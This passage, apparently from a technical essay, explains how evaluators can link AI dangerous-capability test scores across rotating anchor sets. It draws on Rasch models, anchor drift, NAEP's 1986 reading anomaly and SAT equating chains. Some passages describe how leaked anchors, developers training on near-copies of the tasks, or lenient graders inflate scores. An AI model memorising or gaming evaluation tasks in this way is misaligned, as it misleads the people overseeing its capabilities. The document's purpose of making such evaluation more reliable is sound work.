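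A secret anchor set is small enough for the classical methods, so computing time should not be a problem, but the shortage of models remains. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulties of 14,042 questions from the answers of 1,000 openly released models. If half the models solve a task, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is about 0.06 logits with 1,000 models and 0.63 with ten.

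With few models, Bayesian priors can also bias the link. Suppose a retained anchor has a difficulty of 0 on the old scale and −2 on the new one, and that ten new models with an ability of 0 solve it 88% of the time, as the Rasch model predicts. If the analyst uses a normal prior for difficulty with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difficulty on the new scale is about −1.2, so the estimated shift would be 1.2 logits instead of 2. With 1,000 models, the estimated difficulty would be −1.98. Holding the old difficulties fixed avoids this problem, because the analyst no longer estimates them from the new results.

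If all the new models have similar abilities, their results show how hard each task is at that level but not how quickly success rises with ability. The analyst then can't tell whether the unit of the scale has changed. Including a few weaker models in each calibration, even if nobody is worried about what they can do, would make such a change easier to detect.

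## When the anchors themselves become easier

A link through retained anchors depends on the anchors keeping their difficulty over time, an assumption that *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* (Fischer, Rohm and colleagues, 2021) spells out. Anchor drift is a change in an anchor's difficulty that doesn't come from a change in the ability the test measures. If only a few anchors drift, the analyst can often find them, but if they all drift by the same amount, the analyst can't detect it from their results.

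### Why a uniform change looks like growth

The Rasch model predicts success from θ − b, an AI model's ability minus the task's difficulty. If every retained anchor becomes 0.5 logits easier and the AI models stay the same, each difference grows by 0.5. The same happens if the anchors stay the same and every AI model improves by 0.5 logits. Both explanations predict the same success rate on every anchor, so collecting more data from these anchors cannot show which is correct.

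The table shows a link through 16 retained anchors with a true shift of 2.0 logits between the two scales. To isolate the effect of drift, it leaves out sampling noise and the ordinary variation between tasks.

| | No drift | All 16 anchors easier by 0.5 | Three anchors easier by 2.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old difficulty minus new difficulty | 2.0 for all | 2.5 for all | 2.0 for thirteen, 4.67 for three |
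| Estimated shift | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 0 | 0 | 1.07 |
| Linking error (s/√n) | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

Both cases of drift lead the analyst to overestimate every new model by 0.5 logits, or about two months of progress at 3 logits a year. When three anchors cause the error, their residuals stand out, and removing those anchors brings the estimate back to 2.0. When all sixteen cause it, no residuals look unusual. If the anchors also had the ordinary variation of the earlier example, the analyst would report a linking error of 0.125, a quarter of the actual bias.

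Even isolated drift is hard to detect when few models take the test. Ten models whose ability equals an anchor's old difficulty should produce about five successes. If the anchor has become 2.67 logits easier, they should produce about nine. An anchor whose difficulty had not changed would yield nine or more only 1% of the time, but with 16 unchanged anchors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 16%. An anchor that had become only 0.5 logits easier would yield about six successes, too close to five to notice.

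School testing hasn't solved this problem either. In *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, a paper for the US National Research Council, Kolen cites Goldstein's 1983 conclusion that changes in particular questions are hard to separate from changes in the proficiency a test measures.

### Which causes of drift count as capability

NAEP, the US national assessment, included the same question about acid rain in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The question became easier, which Zwick, as cited by Kolen, explains as presumably the result of news coverage rather than better knowledge of science. Pupils may well have known more about acid rain, but that doesn't mean they knew more about science in general.

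Similarly, if a model has memorised the solution to a leaked anchor task, its success on that task is little evidence that it can solve others. But if the solution is a dangerous procedure, the model may be able to repeat it to an attacker, so evaluators should still treat the memorised answer as a hazard.

Developers can also train a model on tasks similar to the anchors without seeing the anchors, for instance by building hundreds of simulated networks for it to break into. The resulting gain is real only to the extent that it carries over to unfamiliar tasks. If a new model gains 1.5 logits on both the anchors and unfamiliar kinds of network, it has become better at breaking into networks. If it gains only 0.5 on the unfamiliar ones, the other 1.0 is specific to tasks like the anchors.

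This kind of training can also distort comparisons between developers. Suppose developer A has done a lot of it and B none, so that the anchors are 0.6 logits easier for A's models than for equally able models from B. A's models then look 0.6 logits stronger than they are. A's private suite also looks 0.6 logits harder than it is, because the same score on it now seems to come from a stronger model.

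Score changes caused by changes to the tasks or the grading never count as changes in capability. Evaluators should treat a revised task, like those METR rewrote for its 2026 suite, as a new one. A changed grader is harder to notice than a changed task because the tasks look the same. If a new grader accepts one in ten of the attempts the old one would have failed, a model that used to score 20% now scores 28%, a gain of 0.44 logits. A model that used to score 80% now scores 82%, a gain of only 0.13 logits. The lenient grader therefore makes all models look better and weak models look closer to strong ones.

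Anchors can also become harder. Kolen notes that questions may become harder as their content becomes dated. An AI task may become harder because it depends on a software package whose latest version no longer works in the test environment, or because a developer trains its models to refuse more requests. Such changes hide growth in capability, which is arguably a more dangerous error than exaggerating it.

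Better tools and larger budgets are the hardest case, because they change what a model can do in practice without changing the model. These invented ability estimates show why it is difficult to say how much of a gain comes from the tools:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| New model | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The total gain is 1.9 logits. The new tools add 0.6 logits with the old model but 0.9 with the new one, which uses them better. The new model is ahead by 1.0 with the old tools and by 1.3 with the new ones. The extra 0.3 comes from using the new model and new tools together, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them.

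To judge what an attacker could do today, evaluators should use the figure of 2.9, provided that attackers can get the tools and afford the computation. If the tools are free to download, the old model has also become more dangerous, even though nobody has retrained it. To judge whether a developer's training produced a better model, evaluators should give the models the same tools before comparing them.

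Evaluators should therefore decide in advance whether θ describes a model alone or a model with the best available tools. They could estimate both by testing each new model with a fixed reference setup and again with the current best one, but this would cost more.

### When one scale no longer describes the tasks

Drift is different from a change in what the tasks measure. Suppose the old anchors are short knowledge questions and the new ones are long tasks that require tools. Model X has an ability of 2 logits on the knowledge questions and 0 on the long tasks, while model Y has 1 and 2. Linking the two sets through X gives an estimated shift of 2 logits, and linking them through Y gives −1. The average of 0.5 is wrong for both models, and a larger sample of models wouldn't fix it, because the two sets measure different skills.

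The warning sign is that the implied shifts differ between models by much more than chance would explain. But this sign may not appear for years. If every developer improves both skills at about the same rate, a single scale will fit well until one developer starts to concentrate on long tasks.

A real example comes from NAEP's main and long-term science assessments in 1996, when boys aged around 13 had a higher median score than girls on both. Kolen reports a gap of 0.34 on the long-term assessment and 0.13 on the main one, measured as a share of half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. He suggests that the long-term assessment's greater use of multiple-choice questions may be part of the reason, though the samples also differed, since one selected pupils by age and the other by school grade.

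Adding a constant to everyone's score can't reconcile two different gaps. Kolen considers links between assessments this different much weaker than links between versions of the same test. A link might also hold in the year of the study but fail in others, and finding out would require repeating the study over several years.

### The NAEP reading anomaly

In 1986, a change in the NAEP test made reading ability appear to fall steeply. The error was in the opposite direction from the earlier examples, but the identification problem was the same.

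NAEP tests national samples of 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds. Its results from 1971 to 1984 showed reading improving and then levelling off. According to *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), the 1986 data showed substantial falls in just two years for 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight improvement for 13-year-olds.

NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, found the drops in reading scores unbelievable, for reasons Rothman (1988) set out in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*. Scores in other subjects looked normal, as did 13-year-olds' reading scores, and test publishers and state officials had seen no similar decline on their own tests. NAEP delayed publication and looked for a cause in its sampling, its statistics and the types of questions. It even considered the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a testing day.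 Lapointe called all of these blind alleys.

The US Education Department appointed a panel of 15 to investigate. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported that the panel concluded the most likely causes were changes in how NAEP designed and administered the test. The 1986 test was held 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test, and pupils had to answer more background questions. The panel also found that the gap between weak and strong pupils had widened a great deal, which an earlier review of averages alone had missed. This suggested that the changes had mainly hurt weaker pupils' scores.

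The panel thought the 1984 results might also have been unusually high. School reforms in 1983 may have caused more pupils to drop out, which would have raised the average among the 17-year-olds who remained. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, disagreed with the majority and argued that the decline was real. She blamed changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics. The chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain so large a fall.

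These arguments couldn't settle the matter because the 1986 pupils had taken only the 1986 version of the test. In 1988, NAEP therefore gave both the 1984 and 1986 versions to a sample of pupils. If comparable pupils tested in the same year do worse on one version, the cause must be the version, not their ability. The experiment measured the combined effect of all the differences between the versions, but it could not, on its own, show how much each change contributed.

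*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990), by Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, reported the results, which Rothman (1990) summarised in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. Reading had declined only slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, and by 1988 it was back at its 1984 level. The large apparent falls probably arose because pupils had met the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. The researchers acknowledged that they didn't fully understand the results, and NAEP again declined to publish the 1986 figures. A later NAEP list of the reading trend years also omits 1986.

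The report's best-known conclusion is "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. AI evaluators could adopt a rule like this if they rotate anchors every four months. If the leading models solve an anchor 18% of the time when it enters the set, the leading models at that point would solve it about 38% of the time one round later, which is still well within its useful range.

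NAEP now tries to keep all testing conditions the same. Its technical note *Context Effects* explains that a question's difficulty depends partly on its position, the questions around it and the time limit. NAEP therefore keeps questions together in fixed blocks and measures change with identical forms and timings. It also prefers to link scales through random samples from the same population rather than through shared questions, because shared questions may not work the same way in both tests. AI evaluators can improve on random samples by running exactly the same model on both tests.

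However, following the rule "do not change the measure" is not enough. The difficulty of the acid rain question changed even though its wording stayed the same. And if evaluators permanently froze tools and budgets at 2026 levels, they would soon underestimate what attackers could do.

The falls also looked wrong because pupils' reading changes slowly, and AI evaluators can't count on that. AI models might gain 3 logits a year, so half a logit of drift would look like slightly faster progress. Control groups would help more. In 1986, the normal scores of the 13-year-olds raised suspicion. An unexplained jump on the cyber anchors alone might do the same, although in AI it could also be real. Haertel pointed out that an assessment isn't much use if people look for other explanations whenever it produces a surprise. This is especially true in danger testing, where a surprising result may be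 the most important one.

### Do tasks keep their difficulty from one group of models to another?

If some tasks are easier for one family of models than for another of equal ability, a link will depend on which families took part. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for such differences among the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families on five public benchmarks, using answers from at least 1,823 models on each. The DIF in the title stands for differential item functioning, the educational measurement term for a question being unusually easy or hard for one group after allowing for ability.

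For each question, they accounted for the models' general strengths, then estimated how much easier or harder the question was for each model family. Within groups of questions similar in topic and difficulty, they kept the half with the smallest differences between families and scored the models again. To avoid circular reasoning, they selected questions using models from half of the publishers and scored only models from the other half. They also scored the models on random selections of questions with the same size and make-up, to see how often rankings change simply because a test is shorter.

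The overall rankings hardly changed. Only 2.5 to 4.2% of comparisons between models from different families reversed. But among pairs that started within one percentage point of each other, 31 to 47% reversed on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11 to 25% for a typical random selection. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, careful selection made no more difference than random selection. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

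This is fairly good evidence that difficulty differs between families, partly because the same patterns appeared in both halves of the owners. The effect on large differences in ability seems to be small. For a model that solves half the tasks, one percentage point is only about 0.04 logits, much less than twenty anchors can measure. But these benchmarks have between 1,267 and 14,042 questions, so family differences can largely average out. They would average out much less over twenty anchors.

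The study is limited as evidence about drift in two ways. Its method can only detect differences that vary from question to question. If every question were easier for one family by the same amount, the analysis would count this as higher ability, so the identification problem remains even with thousands of models. The study also compared families, not successive generations. A new training method might make a whole class of tasks easier at once, so generations could differ more systematically than families do. With enough results on the anchors, evaluators could check this by applying the same method to models grouped by release date.

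Even a single benchmark may not fit one scale well. Depending on the benchmark, the researchers' selection procedure yielded between 8 and 128 dimensions to account for the models' general strengths. The researchers interpret these dimensions only as what was needed to predict the answers well, not as separate abilities.

### What each check can detect

No single check covers every cause of drift. The table assumes that evaluators use the same tools and grader for every task in a comparison.

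| Cause | Dropping misfitting anchors | Fresh parallel tasks | Sealed subset | Rerunning frozen old models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few anchors leak | Yes, if the change is large | Yes, if the average change is large | Yes, if the average change is large | No |
| All the regularly used anchors leak | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developers train on close relatives | Only if some anchors gain more than others | Only if the fresh tasks are different enough | Only if the sealed tasks are different enough | No |
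| Tools or budgets improve | Only if some anchors gain more than others | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluators revise tasks or change the grader | Only if some anchors change more than others | No | No | Yes |

*Equating/Linking with Anchors* describes a standard procedure for dropping anchors that no longer fit. The analyst compares each anchor's fixed difficulty with the difficulty estimated from the current data, and divides the difference by its standard error. Anchors whose difficulty has clearly changed no longer contribute to the link. NAEP applies a similar rule to its long-term assessment, excluding questions that fit the statistical model poorly or whose estimated parameters have changed a lot.

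This procedure assumes that most of the anchors are sound. If thirteen of sixteen become 0.5 logits easier, the other three will seem to have become harder. Dropping those three raises the bias from 0.41 to 0.5 logits. The procedure can also discard real progress, for example if the displaced anchors all test a skill that models have recently learned. Analysts should therefore look for a cause before dropping any anchors, and publish the link both with and without the doubtful ones.

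It also helps to start with spare anchors. In simulations with small pools of questions, Fischer and colleagues found that anchors should make up more than the usual 20% of a test if the questions' slopes differ from what the Rasch model assumes.

Evaluators can write fresh tasks to the same specification as the old anchors and test an old model and a new one on both sets. If the old model solves 50% of each set, while the new one solves 82% of the anchors and 73% of the fresh tasks, the anchors have become about 0.5 logits easier for the new model relative to the fresh tasks. The likely cause is exposure to the anchors.

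Measuring such a difference precisely takes many models. With forty tasks in each group and one model of each age, the standard error would be about 0.7 logits. Eight old and eight new models would reduce it to 0.25, if their results were independent. If the fresh tasks closely resembled the anchors, the comparison would also miss the effect of training on similar tasks, because that training would help with both groups. Some of the fresh tasks should therefore test the same skill in an unfamiliar form.

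Evaluators can seal some anchors after their first calibration and use them perhaps once a year, on the evaluators' own computers. If the regularly used anchors have become easier relative to the sealed ones, the regularly used ones have probably leaked. This check doesn't need an old model, because the difficulty of the sealed anchors is already known. But each use exposes the sealed anchors a little, and they saturate as models improve even if they aren't used, so the sealed set needs harder tasks as well.

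Evaluators can retest an old model, with its weights unchanged, on the same anchors. If its score rises from 50% to 62%, something about the testing has made the anchors about 0.5 logits easier for it. This check is the AI counterpart of NAEP's 1988 experiment, and it can detect a change that affects every anchor equally. If evaluators have kept the old transcripts, they can also have the new grader score them, which separates a change in grading from a change in tools.

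Retesting one old model isn't enough to tell whether the anchors have become easier. When METR ran five models with two sets of testing software, some did better with one and some with the other. New models may also benefit more from better tools than old ones do, in which case the old models' gain understates the effect. And retesting an old model can't show whether newer models have seen the anchors, because the old model finished its training before any recent leak.

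Evaluators who find drift can subtract it from the link, but the correction has its own error. If the linking error is 0.125 logits and the measured drift has a standard error of 0.25 logits, the corrected link has a standard error of about 0.28 logits.

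## How linking error builds up over successive anchor sets

After a few rounds of rotation, none of the tasks from the first anchor set remain in use. To compare a new model with one from several years earlier, evaluators then need a chain of links through all the sets in between, and the error in every link affects the comparison. How fast the total error grows depends mainly on whether the individual errors vary at random or are all in the same direction.

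### Random errors, biases and slopes

Under the Rasch model, chaining means adding up the shifts. Briggs's *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* gives an example with simulated pupils in four school grades. Each grade's test has 20 questions and shares ten of them with the next grade's test. The three estimated shifts are 0.817, 0.567 and 0.401 logits, which puts the top grade 1.785 logits above the bottom one. The true shifts are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1.8. The first estimate is slightly too large and the second too small, so their errors partly cancel.

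If k links have independent errors and each has a standard error of e, their variances add:

standard error of the chain = √(k × e²) = e√k

Nine links, each with a standard error of 0.125 logits, therefore have a combined standard error of 0.375 logits. The 95% interval extends about 0.74 logits either way, which is roughly three months of progress at 3 logits a year.

A bias that is the same in every link adds up along the chain. If each link overestimates the shift by c, a chain of k links overestimates the total shift by k × c, so nine links biased by 0.05 logits give a total bias of 0.45 logits. Evaluators would hardly notice a bias of 0.05 in a single link whose standard error is 0.125, but from the seventh link on, the accumulated bias is larger than the accumulated standard error. Uniform anchor drift could cause such a bias, for example if developers keep training their models on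 tasks similar to the anchors.

Each link uses a slope to convert the unit of one scale to that of another, and errors in these slopes multiply. If each of five links is 5% too steep, the chain stretches the scale by a factor of 1.05⁵, or about 1.28. Two models that are 2 logits apart on the newest scale would then appear 2.55 logits apart on the oldest.

| Links | Standard error from random errors of 0.125 | Total bias from 0.05 per link | Typical error from both | Stretch if each link is 5% too steep |
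|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.280 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 28% |
| 9 | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 55% |
| 16 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 118% |

The last column assumes that every slope is wrong in the same direction. If the slope errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, as the squares of shifts do, and five typical errors of 5% stretch or shrink the scale by only about 11%. The Rasch model avoids estimating slopes by setting them all to 1, but this doesn't help if the unit changes. Costa estimated a slope of 1.2 for METR's revision, and ignoring a slope of that size in five successive revisions would distort distances by a factor of about 2.5.

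Random error distorts estimates of long-run growth rates less as the chain lengthens. With staggered retirement every four months, nine links cover three years, in which the leading models would gain 9 logits. The standard error over nine links is 0.375 logits, or about 4% of that gain, compared with 12.5% over a single link, in which the models would gain 1 logit. But a constant bias of 0.05 logits per link remains 5% of the growth however long the chain becomes.

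### When neighbouring links share tasks or models

The square-root rule requires independent errors, but neighbouring links often share tasks. Under staggered retirement, each anchor stays in four successive sets, so it contributes to three links. Its errors across those links can cancel or reinforce each other, depending on how its difficulty changes.

If an anchor seems unusually easy in the second period and returns to normal in the third, the first link's shift is too large and the second link's is too small, so the two errors cancel. But if developers' training makes the anchor a little easier in every period, the errors in all three links go in the same direction and add up.

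The table shows nine links, each carrying over fifteen of the twenty anchors. In all three cases, the differences within each link have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits and average zero over many tasks, so the usual formula gives a linking error of 0.13 per link.

| How each anchor's difficulty changes | Standard error after nine links |
|---|---|
| It fluctuates around a fixed value | 0.25 |
| Each change is permanent and unrelated to the last | 0.39 |
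| It keeps moving at its own steady rate | 0.64 |

Comparing an anchor's change in one link with its change in the next helps an analyst tell these cases apart, which is impossible when looking at one link at a time. Over many anchors, the correlation between successive changes should be about −0.5 in the first case, 0 in the second and close to 1 in the third.

Links that have no tasks in common can also have correlated errors if they share models. Suppose half of the second anchor set comes from the first, and the other half carries over to the third. By chance, the models in the second period do 0.2 logits better on the older half than their ability predicts. If the average difficulty of the second set defines its zero point, the older half appears 0.1 logits too easy and the newer half 0.1 too hard. Both links then overestimate the shift by 0.1, so the errors add up to 0.2 instead of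 partly cancelling.

### Evidence from the SAT

Testing organisations have worried about accumulated error for decades because they convert scores from each new version of an exam to the scale of earlier versions, a process called equating. *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings* (Guo, 2010) derives a formula for the standard error after a series of anchor-based equatings that adjust only the zero point and unit of the scale. Analysts can use summary statistics to update this error after each new link, without reanalysing old answers.

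Guo warns that accumulated error can become large enough to matter compared with the standard error of measurement, the uncertainty in one person's score. The same could happen with AI models. In the earlier example with ten new models, a single link hardly changed the standard error of one model's ability, but nine links would raise it from 0.52 to 0.64 logits. Nine links would also raise the standard error of the ten models' average ability from 0.16 to 0.41 logits.

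In *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2011) used data from 44 SAT administrations to compare single-link conversions with the operational conversions, which drew on several links. The single-link conversions moved further from the operational ones as the number of equatings grew, and they showed some instability that wasn't obvious in the operational data.

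The researchers explain this drift as a random walk. Each new link builds on the previous ones, so an early error affects all later scores. A random walk can move in one direction for a while, which could look like a real trend. With AI anchors, a few positive errors in a row might be mistaken for faster progress.

The study didn't measure equating error directly because nobody knew the correct conversions. It shows that the two sets of results moved apart and the single-link results were less stable, but the operational conversions may have contained errors too.

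In a follow-up, *A Comparison of Raw-to-Scale Conversion Consistency Between Single- and Multiple-Linking*, Liu, Guo and Dorans (2014) compared equating to one, two or three old versions. The earlier advice not to base every link on a single old test comes from this study. With one old version, scores drifted, and their averages and spreads became more variable over time. The researchers recommend multiple links whenever possible, but note that this exposes more old questions and competes with trying out new ones.

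A more direct way to check a chain is to give the old and new tests again at the same time. *A Scale Drift Study* (Liu, Curley and Low, 2009) did this with SAT versions from 1994 and 2001, given to students in 2005. Comparing the new conversion with the original showed that the verbal scale had drifted upwards and the mathematics scale downwards by a similar amount. *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2012) later compared versions from 2005 and 2010 and found at most a moderate upward drift in both reading and mathematics.

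Haberman, Guo and colleagues (2008), in *Consistency of SAT I Reasoning Test Score Conversions*, found that conversions between April 1995 and December 2003 were very stable, except at extreme scores. This is compatible with the drift that the 2005 administration revealed if that drift was small compared with the ordinary variation between test versions. The exception for extreme scores matters for AI evaluators because the leading models will often have extreme scores on the older anchors.

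### Chains that return to their starting point

If a chain of links begins and ends with the same test, every score should come back unchanged, so the correct result is known. Gafni and Melamed (1990), in *Using the Circular Equating Paradigm for Comparison of Linear Equating Models*, used such chains to study Israel's university entrance exam. Each of their five chains linked one version back to itself through two or three others, for a total of three or four links. They repeated this for five subtests with three equating methods.

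For comparison, the researchers linked the April 1985 results of this version directly to its results two months later. The single link generally had a smaller error than the chains, as theory predicts. But longer chains didn't consistently have larger errors than shorter ones. One chain was identical to another except for one additional version, yet on some subtests it had the smaller error under all three methods.

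This result is less surprising given the size of the expected difference. If errors are independent, the standard error for four links should be only 15% larger than for three, because √4/√3 is about 1.15. If the errors are also normally distributed, a four-link chain will be closer to the true value than a separate three-link chain about 45% of the time, and a single link should be closer than a three-link chain in two cases out of three. The data were therefore reasonably likely to show the benefit of a single link, but unlikely to show the difference between three links and four.

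The links also differed in quality. Gafni and Melamed suggest that a longer chain through similar groups of test takers could have a smaller error than a shorter one through dissimilar groups. They say differences in test length may also matter, although the pattern was clear for only one subtest.

Simulations can average out chance. Wiberg simulated four test administrations under 39 sets of conditions, repeating each one 500 times. A direct link from the last test to the first always had the smallest bias, and a chain through both intermediate tests always had the largest. The differences in bias were small when the tests and groups were similar, but grew when the tests differed in difficulty and the groups in ability, as successive AI anchor sets and the models tested on them would.

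Circular chains also tend to hide steady anchor drift. If anchors become easier over time, links forward in time have the opposite error to links backward in time. A chain that returns to its starting date contains both kinds, so the errors tend to cancel. In a real series of anchor sets, all the links run in one direction, so the errors add up.

The entrance exam did show errors adding up, but across subtests rather than along a chain. In one chain, the Tucker method, one of the three equating methods, gave errors with the same sign on all five subtests, so they added up in the total score. Each of the other two methods gave three errors with one sign and two with the other, so they partly cancelled.

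### *Growing Pains* and chains of AI benchmarks

The closest test with AI models is in *Growing Pains* by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), who added benchmark datasets to a common scale one at a time and checked whether errors increased along the chain. One experiment used 395 models and the six datasets of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The other used 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU.

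The method works as follows:

1. The researchers fit a statistical model to the first dataset, using the answers of a group of reference models. The statistical model allows for several abilities and gives each question its own slope.
2. They group similar questions and choose one representative from each group as an anchor.
3. When a new dataset arrives, they estimate the parameters of its questions while holding those of all earlier anchors fixed. They then choose anchors from the new dataset too.
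4. A new AI model answers only the accumulated anchors. The researchers estimate its abilities and predict its score on the full datasets.

With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were within 2 to 3 percentage points of the full scores on average. The error stayed roughly the same as the chain grew, and calibrating all the datasets jointly was no more accurate. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.94 on the leaderboard and 0.98 on MMLU.

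The leaderboard result is more impressive because 100 anchors were less than 12% of each dataset. Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so there was little left to predict. Averaging the scores on 100 randomly chosen questions also gave a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU. But the leaderboard chain had only five additions, too few to say much about long chains.

The order of the datasets is a more serious limitation. Habba and colleagues put them in random order, so later datasets weren't systematically harder and the earlier anchors didn't become too easy for the models. With dangerous capability anchors, each set would be harder than the last, and the newest models would solve nearly all the old tasks. A test closer to this situation would order datasets by difficulty and models by release date, and calibrate each dataset using only the models available at the time.

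Prediction errors are also an incomplete measure of drift. If a bad link raises the estimated abilities of all new models and the difficulties of all new tasks by 0.4 logits, the predicted scores on the new tasks don't change. In *Growing Pains*, the older anchors also contribute to the ability estimates, so such an error might make predictions somewhat less accurate. But if the models had saturated the older anchors, those anchors would have little influence on the estimates.

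The experiments also needed many more models than evaluators of hazardous skills are likely to have. Errors on the leaderboard were unstable with 25 reference models and stabilized only with about 100, although 25 were enough on MMLU. Choosing the questions with the steepest slopes as anchors made predictions considerably worse than choosing a representative spread. This is another reason not to select anchors only for how sharply they separate today's models.

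### Several links per period

Evaluators can slow the growth of random error by linking each new set to more than one earlier set. For example, if they average links to the previous two sets, and every link has an independent error of 0.125 logits, the standard error after nine changes falls from 0.375 to about 0.20 logits. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because links across two changes have fewer informative tasks and models, and the two links share some results.

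Several links also provide a consistency check, because the direct link from the third set to the first should agree with the sum of the two shorter links. If the three links have independent standard errors of 0.125 logits each, the discrepancy has a standard error of about 0.22 logits. A discrepancy of more than 0.4 logits would be a reason to look for faulty tasks, changed tools or a model that behaved unusually.

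Neither averaging nor this check protects against steady drift. If anchors become 0.05 logits easier in each period, each short link is biased by 0.05 and the link across two periods is biased by 0.10. Two short links added together then have the same bias as the long link, so the check finds no disagreement, and averaging the two estimates still leaves a bias of 0.45 logits after nine changes.

### Direct links to a reference period

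Linking each new anchor set directly to one reference period avoids a chain of links. *Comparison of Simultaneous Linking and Separate Calibration with Stocking-Lord Method* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares chained and direct links in a simulation of 15 administrations, each with 1,500 test takers and 50 questions. In the chained design, successive tests shared 40% of their questions. In the other design, repeated blocks of questions linked every test directly to the first. Errors increased gradually in the chained design but showed no clear increase with direct links.

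The increase was very small in absolute terms, which isn't surprising given 1,500 test takers per administration. The simulated population also changed slowly, by at most 0.05 standard deviations between administrations, and no question drifted in difficulty. Under these conditions, reusing questions made the estimates more accurate. AI evaluators would have far fewer test takers, and their old anchors would saturate.

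A direct link works only over a limited range of ability. After 9 logits of growth, a leading model would have a 99.99% chance of solving each task in the first set. An estimate of its ability from 20 such tasks would have a standard error of about 20 logits.

Older models can extend the range, because evaluators can choose ones whose ability falls between the difficulty levels of the two sets. In the table, each link relies on five models halfway between the sets it connects. Each model attempts twenty anchors from both sets, and different links use different models. The figures include random noise in the models' results but not error from the choice of tasks.

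| Distance between linked sets | Links needed for 9 logits | Standard error of one link | Standard error of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 logit | 9 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 3 logits | 3 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 4.5 logits | 2 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 9 logits | 1 | 1.36 | 1.36 |

Links of about 3 logits work best in this example. Shorter links are each more precise, but the chain needs more of them. With a single link of 9 logits, the models solve almost all the old anchors and almost none of the new ones, and the formula probably understates the error. So evaluators who introduce slightly harder anchors every few months could add a link to every third set.

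### Does joint calibration remove the chain?

With joint calibration, the analyst doesn't have to choose a sequence of links. The chain is still there, though, because the calculation can only use connections that exist in the data.

Briggs illustrates this with the four school grades. The lowest grade takes questions 1 to 20, the next 11 to 30, then 21 to 40, and the highest 31 to 50. The lowest and highest grades have no questions in common, so any comparison between them depends on the two grades in between, even if all the answers are combined in one table.

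In a simplified case, an analyst has ten anchor sets and nine links, each between neighbouring sets. Fixing the first set's zero point leaves nine unknown positions and nine links to estimate them. The best-fitting positions reproduce every link exactly, so the distance from the first set to the last is the sum of the nine shifts, and its standard error is still 0.375.

Additional routes reduce the error if they contain useful information. The variances behave like electrical resistances. Those of links in series add up, while parallel routes have a lower combined variance than any one route alone. If the chain has variance V₁ and an independent direct link has variance V₂, the best combination has

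combined variance = 1 / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂)

A direct link as precise as the chain would reduce the standard error from 0.375 to 0.27. But if the only direct evidence comes from five new models attempting the first anchor set, which is 9 logits below their ability, the direct link has a standard error of about 9 logits. Including it reduces the error only from 0.3750 to 0.3747. So even when the same models have attempted the earliest and latest sets, the comparison can still depend almost entirely on the sets in between.

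Simulations by Liu, Kim and colleagues support this conclusion. The researchers tested simultaneous linking, which estimates the difficulties separately for each administration and then fits all the links in one step. In the chained design, errors accumulated with both this method and step-by-step linking, and the two methods differed minimally. The researchers caution against claiming that simultaneous linking completely prevents accumulation.

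Joint methods give more weight to precise routes and use indirect connections that an analyst might overlook. But separate calibration makes it easier to notice when a particular anchor has drifted, because each period has its own estimate. Earlier research that Liu, Kim and colleagues cite also found that joint calibration can introduce bias when a test measures more than one ability, while separate calibration is less sensitive to this. AI evaluators could therefore calibrate each period separately to check the anchors, then use a joint calculation for the final estimates.

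### Carrying the uncertainty forward

Whichever method they use, analysts need to include the uncertainty from earlier links in the error they report for later results. If they treat the estimated position of the ninth set as exact when they add the tenth, the reported error will cover only the newest link.

*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this for the Duolingo English Test, a language exam whose questions change continually. The method, consensus calibration, analyses each period separately and represents the uncertainty with many draws, which are sets of parameter values that are plausible given the data. It calculates a new link for each draw and applies it to all the questions, so the converted difficulties vary more between draws when the link is uncertain.

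The method then combines the estimates for questions that appear in several periods. Each period's analysis has its own prior for the questions, so combining four periods directly would count prior assumptions four times. To correct for this, the researchers subtract the four priors and add one back. They can add a new period without reanalysing all the old answers.

The study tested the method on about a year of data, in four quarterly periods with hundreds of thousands of test takers each. The estimated question locations, which correspond roughly to difficulties, correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data. The reported uncertainties were on average 6 to 9% too small, depending on how many answers the questions had received. This is a good result for such a large test, but each period was linked directly to the same reference period, so the study didn't test a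 long chain of links.

AI evaluators would have to adapt consensus calibration in at least two ways. First, the method assumes that different people take the test in each period, so it could count some results more than once if the same AI model appears in several periods to help link them. Second, it describes the uncertainty of each question separately and doesn't capture how a bad link shifts the estimates for all questions together. An analyst who averaged over many tasks as if their errors were independent would underestimate the error of the average.

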